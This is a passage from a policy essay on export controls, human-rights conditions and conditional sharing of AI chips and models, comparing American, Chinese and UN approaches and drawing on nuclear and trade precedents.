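The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative is broader and weaker. The United States and some partners launched it in 2021 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct in March 2023. Thompson Hine's *Summit for Democracy Subscribing States Issue Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) lists 24 members, including Bulgaria but not China or Israel. Under the code, members should control exports to users who pose an "unacceptable risk" of human-rights abuses and seek assurances from buyers (Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), *Code of Conduct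 for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*). The code does not define that risk or require members to publish refusals, so no one can count how often it has stopped a sale.

The main American tool is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods or technology to a company on it. Officials can list a company if they have "specific and articulable facts" showing that it acts against American security or foreign policy, and since 2023 the grounds have expressly included "protecting human rights worldwide" (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls*, 2023). That year the government listed five Chinese entities over repression and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang (Mayer Brown, 2023).

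A listing restricts what the surveillance company can buy. It makes the company's cameras harder to build, but does not otherwise stop the company from selling them to a police force in Africa. It is not a complete ban on purchases either, since the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

Sandvine is the best example of a company reforming after the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. The department listed Sandvine in February 2024 because governments had used its products for mass censorship and to target activists. It removed the company eight months later, after Sandvine had left 32 undemocratic countries, begun leaving 24 more, and put human-rights experts in its leadership, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant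 Corporate Reforms* (2024). Sandvine had a lot to lose because it was a Canadian company that depended on American suppliers and customers. A listing puts less pressure on a Chinese company whose main customer is its own government.

American officials now seem to use this power mostly for other purposes. They added 142 names to the list in 2025, but the examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* concern computing, hypersonic weapons and Iranian drones, and none concerns human rights. They added no names in the first half of 2026 (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). The Treasury has also lifted sanctions on people linked to the spyware maker Intellexa, which The Record called a stark reversal of Biden's policy.

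In July 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered the city's cameras directly. It would have required licences for facial recognition designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning (Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024)). A later list of the department's rules shows a proposal on crime-control items, possibly this one, as withdrawn (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*).

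### Would refusing the sale help?

Critics of controls on access to AI point out that suppliers can't withhold only the repressive uses of a general-purpose model, because a model that sorts complaints to city hall by topic can also sort citizens by loyalty. This objection is strong for language models but weak for crowd-scanning systems. Those systems combine cameras, a watchlist and live alerts, and an official can recognise them from the product description.

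For language models, the alternative is to control their use. The developer of a hosted model can ban government censorship and mass surveillance in its terms and close accounts that break them, as OpenAI did. But the developer acts only after the misuse has started and may not recognise it, and a ministry can avoid this control by running an open-weight model. Controlling use can also work for cameras if the supplier keeps some control after delivery. The supplier could require an independent record of every watchlist search and stop updates if the police add protesters to the watchlist. But its leverage shrinks with time, because updates matter less once the cameras work well enough.

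A second objection is that a refused buyer will go to someone else, as Pakistan did when it got a Chinese firewall. But that firewall also needed American and French parts, and most of the surveillance AI that autocracies bought before 2021 was not Chinese. If the democracies that make these products refused together, buyers would have fewer choices and probably worse equipment. They could still buy from China, whose companies could expand to meet the demand, so refusal is more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it. A delay can matter because governments seem to buy this equipment during unrest. Licensing officials could therefore pause approvals of crowd-scanning systems for any undemocratic country with a sudden wave of protests.

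A supplier has a reason to refuse a sale even when refusing would change nothing in the buyer's country. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to avoid contributing to abuses, and make no exception for cases where a competitor would do the same.

Whether a supplier's refusal to sell harms hospitals and schools depends on the product. A city that cannot buy crowd-scanning software loses no medical care, but hospitals and schools may lose a lot if their country cannot buy chips or cloud services. Export rules can partly separate civil uses from dangerous ones. Since September 2025, for instance, American officials have presumed that they will approve exports to Syria for telecommunications, water, power and other civil services, while keeping their restrictions on dangerous uses and users. Such rules are hard to enforce because a health ministry can lend its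 servers to the police. Suppliers can more easily restrict a hosted service to hospital use than they can restrict a rack of chips.

Suppliers can also bypass the state and give access directly to civil society. Investigators at the Syrian Archive, for example, have used image recognition to search war videos for cluster munitions. During Iran's protests in September 2022, the US Treasury widened an exemption from its sanctions so that American companies could offer ordinary Iranians cloud services and anti-surveillance tools, while the sanctions on the government stayed in place. But the exemption did not require companies to offer anything, and in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in Iran.

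A government can block a foreign AI service, or arrest an activist and read the chat history on her phone. An open-weight model on her laptop may suit her better than a more capable hosted one, because it works without the internet and sends nothing abroad. Larger projects are harder to hide from the state. A regional computing pool could reserve chips for universities, hospitals and newspapers and publish a list of users, but the host government would still control the building and the electricity.

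## Offering access in return for accepting norms

Under *conditional access*, a supplier offers chips, models or help only to those who accept stated rules. For example, a government that hosts a regional computing pool might agree to publish a list of the pool's users, or to limit police use of facial recognition, if it could not get the chips otherwise. If such exchanges work, sharing AI would help spread norms instead of competing with that goal.

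Governments make similar deals in other fields. The Nagoya Protocol, a biodiversity agreement, is crudely a payment for genetic resources, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The AI version exchanges technology for good conduct, which is harder to inspect than genetic material.

### Two proposals

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, named his plan after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for sharing civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, asks member states for three commitments:

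- regulate frontier AI at home to prevent global catastrophes;
- share the benefits of safe AI, especially with members in the Global South;
- keep high-risk AI away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The shared benefits compensate members for the cost of regulating, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, presents several options instead of a single plan. It treats safety conditions as one possible use of sharing, alongside economic development and technological independence.

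| | O'Keefe | Dennis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What suppliers share | subsidised use of models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training, cash | compute, data and skills; or access to finished models; or part of the profits |
| Who qualifies | most states that accept all three commitments | depends on the scheme, but mainly low- and middle-income countries |
| Who verifies | international inspectors, fellow members, and powerful members' intelligence services | no single body; options include audits, checks by cloud companies and monitoring features built into chips |
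| What a cheat loses | membership, and with it frontier chips and models | the shared benefit, if the scheme has conditions |

O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. He thinks the plan would need China if China learned to make its own advanced chips. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost.

Other versions focus more on monitoring or trade. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, with compute as the basis for regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a certification scheme that requires countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

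Human rights are mostly missing from these bargains. O'Keefe wants safety standards "narrowly tailored" to global catastrophes, so a government could meet them all and still use facial recognition to arrest protesters. Dennis and colleagues list intrusive surveillance among the risks of sharing AI, but the conditions they discuss are mainly about safety. A supplier that wanted to promote both safety and human rights would have to add human-rights conditions, which would make joining less attractive to the governments that most need them.

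### Why a government would join, and why it might cheat

Suppose access is worth 100 to a government, but the duties attached to it reduce the value of joining to 80. The government joins if a rival supplier offers something worth 70 with no conditions, but declines if the rival's offer is worth 85.

A government that has joined may still cheat, for example by skipping safety tests or diverting chips meant for hospitals to its police. Suppose it gains 15 by cheating and loses 30 if caught. Inspectors then need at least a 50% chance of catching it to deter it, because at any lower chance its expected loss is less than the 15 it gains.

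An expelled government can take the rival's offer. If expulsion is the only penalty, the government loses the difference between 80 and what the rival supplies. If that loss is 30, the rival must be offering 50.

| Rival's offer, without conditions | Does the government join? | Loss if expelled | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 80 | 19% |
| 50 | yes | 30 | 50% |
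| 70 | yes | 10 | even 100% is not enough |
| 85 | no | | |

When the rival's offer is worth between 65 and 80, the government joins and then cheats, no matter how good the inspectors are. A supplier that looked only at which governments had joined would wrongly conclude that the scheme was working.

Paying for compliance can persuade a government to join without removing its incentive to cheat. If the supplier covers half the cost of the safety tests, joining is worth 90, more than a rival offer of 85. But if expelled, the government could take the rival offer and lose only 5, so it would still cheat. The supplier would need a further penalty, such as a deposit that the government forfeits.

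A government that already limits police surveillance gives up almost nothing by accepting human-rights duties. For one that relies on surveillance to stay in power, those duties might reduce the value of joining from 100 to 40. Rights conditions will therefore tend to attract governments that would have behaved fairly well anyway.

The form of access affects the penalty for breaking the norms. O'Keefe worries that a state could "still walk away with shared assets", such as chips and model weights. Hosted access avoids this problem and gives the supplier the most leverage, but leaves the recipient with the least independence.

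Recipients also have to trust the supplier. If a government sees a 20% chance of losing access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, the value of access falls to 80 and the value of joining to 60, so a rival offer worth 70 is more attractive. This worry has been realistic since June 2026, when a US government order against Fable 5 cut off every foreign customer. Dennis and colleagues expect poorer countries to be sceptical of promises in any case, because only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

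Sharing technology could also make competition between leading states more dangerous. A country that is far behind may decide that racing is pointless, but shared technology could bring it close enough to try. Dennis and colleagues therefore want the effect on such races examined before anyone adopts a sharing proposal.

### What the nuclear bargain achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members with nuclear weapons also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

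About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine states in the world have nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much Article IV contributed to this. Japan and West Germany, for example, also had American security guarantees, which probably mattered more to them than help with reactors.

There is evidence that civilian nuclear help itself made weapons more likely to spread. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially if they later faced a security threat. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civilian programmes train the engineers and supply the materials that a weapons programme needs. India made the plutonium for its 1974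 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

If AI works the same way, conditional access pays governments in a currency that helps them break their promise. But other researchers have disputed or qualified the nuclear finding:

- **The type of help may matter more than the amount.** Matthew Kroenig argued in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that the main danger is sensitive help, such as weapon designs or plants that can make bomb material.
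- **Civilian programmes also restrain governments.** Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes provide skills, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly.
- **The treaty seems to have helped.** Fuhrmann himself, with Yonatan Lupu, concluded in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) that the treaty had reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that governments choose whether to join.

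Governments already interested in a bomb may have sought civilian help for that reason. Fuhrmann tried to account for this, but secret ambitions are hard to measure.

Together, these studies support conditional sharing more than unconditional sharing. Miller's argument also fits the model above, because a country that depends on foreign fuel has more to lose if it cheats. For AI, Kroenig's distinction suggests being most careful with large chip clusters and the weights of dangerous models, and more generous with hosted services.

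The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weakest on verification. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a chip used to analyse hospital scans can also be used to search for protesters without any material going missing. Even nuclear inspections missed a great deal when they covered only what governments declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites, but the full extent of its secret weapons programme emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. A police server room would be easy to hide, unlike a data centre big enough to train a frontier model, which would use too much electricity to conceal easily.

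AI chips also have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe acknowledges, so cutting off a country's supply would hurt more innocent people.

The suppliers have also made exceptions to their own rules. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, allowed civilian sales to India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. There were strategic and commercial reasons for the exemption, but it showed other governments that a sufficiently important country could get access to nuclear trade without accepting the treaty's obligations.

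### Human-rights conditions in trade agreements

Trade is a closer precedent for rights conditions. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton compared 177 countries between 1972 and 2002. Trade agreements that tied their benefits to human rights in an enforceable way were associated with less repression, while agreements with only vague or unenforceable rights language were not. This approach can work even if a government doesn't believe in the norm, as long as it wants the trade.

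Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt replied in 2013 that governments willing to improve are more likely to sign strict agreements. Once Spilker and Böhmelt accounted for this, strict agreements no longer appeared to reduce repression. A supplier of AI would find it similarly hard to show that it had caused its members' good behaviour.

Cambodia shows how a rival can weaken conditions on access. In August 2020, the EU withdrew trade preferences from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to Europe over serious violations of political and labour rights. Two months later, Cambodia signed a free-trade agreement with China. The agreement probably did not replace all the lost sales, but the government had another market to turn to, and in 2023 it kept the main opposition party out of the national election.

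### What China offers

China led the drafting of General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024, with American support. The resolution encourages governments to help developing countries with AI skills, infrastructure and technology. Like other such resolutions, it is not binding. It has no budget of its own and sets no conditions that a country must meet before receiving help.

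The follow-up has mainly been training and networks. China promised ten AI workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Global Issues reported in July 2026 that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that China was courting developing countries with a package of training and infrastructure at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". Governments that agree with him have an obvious reason to favour a supplier that imposes no rules.

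Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones among them. Eight more countries, including Iran, Sudan, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

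WAICO's aims include widening access to AI and promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy systems. It is also meant to harmonise technical standards and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also lists joint research. None of these accounts mentions a safety test or human-rights standard that countries must meet to join. When WAICO was proposed, a Chinese official said that any willing government could join and that the first job would be to draft technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

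It is too early to judge what WAICO delivers. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to ratify it (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was still working to get the organisation running, with a focus on capacity-building in the Global South (Yicai, 2026).

For some members, WAICO has little competition. Dennis and colleagues report that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, Iran, Russia or Venezuela in January 2025. China can win over a government without being generous if the United States offers it nothing of value. Other members are keeping their options open. Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July and signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. Brazil and Indonesia are also founding members, and since November 2026 exporters have needed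 a licence to send advanced American chips to either country.

### What the United States offers

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 through an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It works in four steps:

1. A group of companies designs a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications.
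2. The group names the countries or regions where it wants to sell the package.
3. The Commerce Department, with other agencies, chooses which proposals to support.
4. The government helps with the sale, for instance through diplomacy, loans, guarantees or insurance.

Packages must comply with American export controls and include cybersecurity measures. The order does not require buyers to test models for dangerous capabilities or respect human rights when using them, though existing law sometimes adds conditions. For example, the US International Development Finance Corporation must consider workers' rights in the countries where it supports projects. The programme's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

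The table compares the three offers.

| | American AI Exports Program | Resolution 78/311 | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | none; companies propose the markets | all UN members | 38 founding members |
| Terms | commercial sales, possibly with public finance | voluntary cooperation | a treaty, still awaiting ratification by most members in November 2026 |
| Money or compute | no fixed amount in the order | no budget; training and a network have followed | no published amount; still setting up |
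| Safety or security conditions | cybersecurity and export controls | none that bind recipients | safe AI is an aim, not a published entry test |
| Human-rights conditions | none in the order | none that bind recipients | none published |

The largest known American approvals went through export licences instead. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent. Each allowance equals roughly 130,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the cap that Biden's Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole country. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

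Conditions on access can work. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as it sought American technology, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. China could not offer G42 chips as good as Nvidia's, so refusing would have left the company with worse ones.

But the United States has used this leverage mainly for strategic ends. CNAS (2025) recommended safeguards on Gulf data centres partly to keep the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. The Carnegie Endowment likewise suggested using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". By July 2026, Washington had relaxed chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in a conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MITSMR Middle East. A government watching these deals would conclude that it can get chips by being loyal and securing its data centres, and that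 its treatment of critics hardly affects its access.

Before Trump returned to office, the United States also launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with a pledge of $100 million for training and wider access. The biggest American AI companies expect to spend about 7,500 times as much on infrastructure in 2026. A $100 million offer would do some good, but few governments would change their police laws to get it.

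So neither power is offering the exchange that O'Keefe proposed. The United States attaches conditions about security and China, while China has published almost no conditions on use. If either began to demand respect for human rights, a government that disliked the demand could turn to the other.

### Coercion and dependence

Critics object that conditional access lets powerful countries dictate to weak ones. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that AI develops within existing imbalances of power. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a supplier could exploit these imbalances. It could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could supply a model generously until a country's public services depend on it, then add new demands.

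Philosophers often separate an offer from a threat by asking what happens to the person who refuses, an approach Robert Nozick developed in *Coercion* (1969). Suppose a government can already buy some chips. A supplier that will provide more if the government accepts safety tests is making an offer, because the government can refuse and still buy the original chips. It would be a threat if the supplier blocked the original purchase and then sold the same chips with conditions attached.

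A threat can still be justified, as when governments refuse to sell bomb material to a country that rejects inspections. The justification depends on the danger to other people, so it supports requiring a country to secure the weights of a hazardous model, but not requiring it to use only the supplier's cloud or give up building competing models. Dennis and colleagues mention the last two as possible conditions. They also point to clean-energy projects under the Kyoto Protocol, where restrictive intellectual-property terms made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology.

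Conditions on access may also make countries less willing to take part in safety governance at all. The World Internet Conference argues that export controls have this effect. China has an interest in that conclusion, but a government that sees safety mainly as a reason others give for denying it chips could plausibly react this way.

One argument for conditions is that supply without them creates dependence too. If a ministry runs on a Chinese company's cloud, the company can raise prices or stop updates, whatever the contract says about human rights. Supply described as unconditional can also carry unwritten conditions. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher et al., 2018) found that African countries that voted with China at the UN and did not recognise Taiwan tended to receive more Chinese aid. When conditions are written down, a government at least knows what it has to do to keep its access.

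This reply is strong against hosted services but weaker against open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them. In this respect, China's support for open models may offer poorer countries more independence than an American subscription does.

Competition between suppliers can protect recipients from coercion, but it weakens good conditions as well as bad ones. Diego Hernandez found in 2017 that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans in African countries that also received Chinese aid. An AI supplier that required safety tests would probably face the same pressure to relax them, unless China and the United States agreed on a few common requirements. The two governments are most likely to agree on safety requirements that protect both countries, such as securing the weights of dangerous models, because they disagree much more about rights.

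Some help should come without conditions because the supplier benefits from giving it. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, since a collision in orbit endangers everyone's satellites. Sharing fixes for software flaws and tools for detecting epidemics also benefits the supplier. Withholding them from a repressive government would mostly harm its people, and might harm the supplier too.

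O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in identifying which benefits would make the bargain attractive, and to help shape the whole package from the start. They would probably also ask for limits on the supplier, such as a year's notice before any non-emergency cut-off and an independent panel to decide whether a recipient had broken the rules. Such limits would reduce the supplier's freedom but could attract more members. In the example above, a 20% risk of an arbitrary cut-off reduced the value of joining from 80 to 60, so the government chose a rival offer worth 70. A guarantee that removed the risk would restore the value to 80, and the government would join even if the supplier offered no additional chips.
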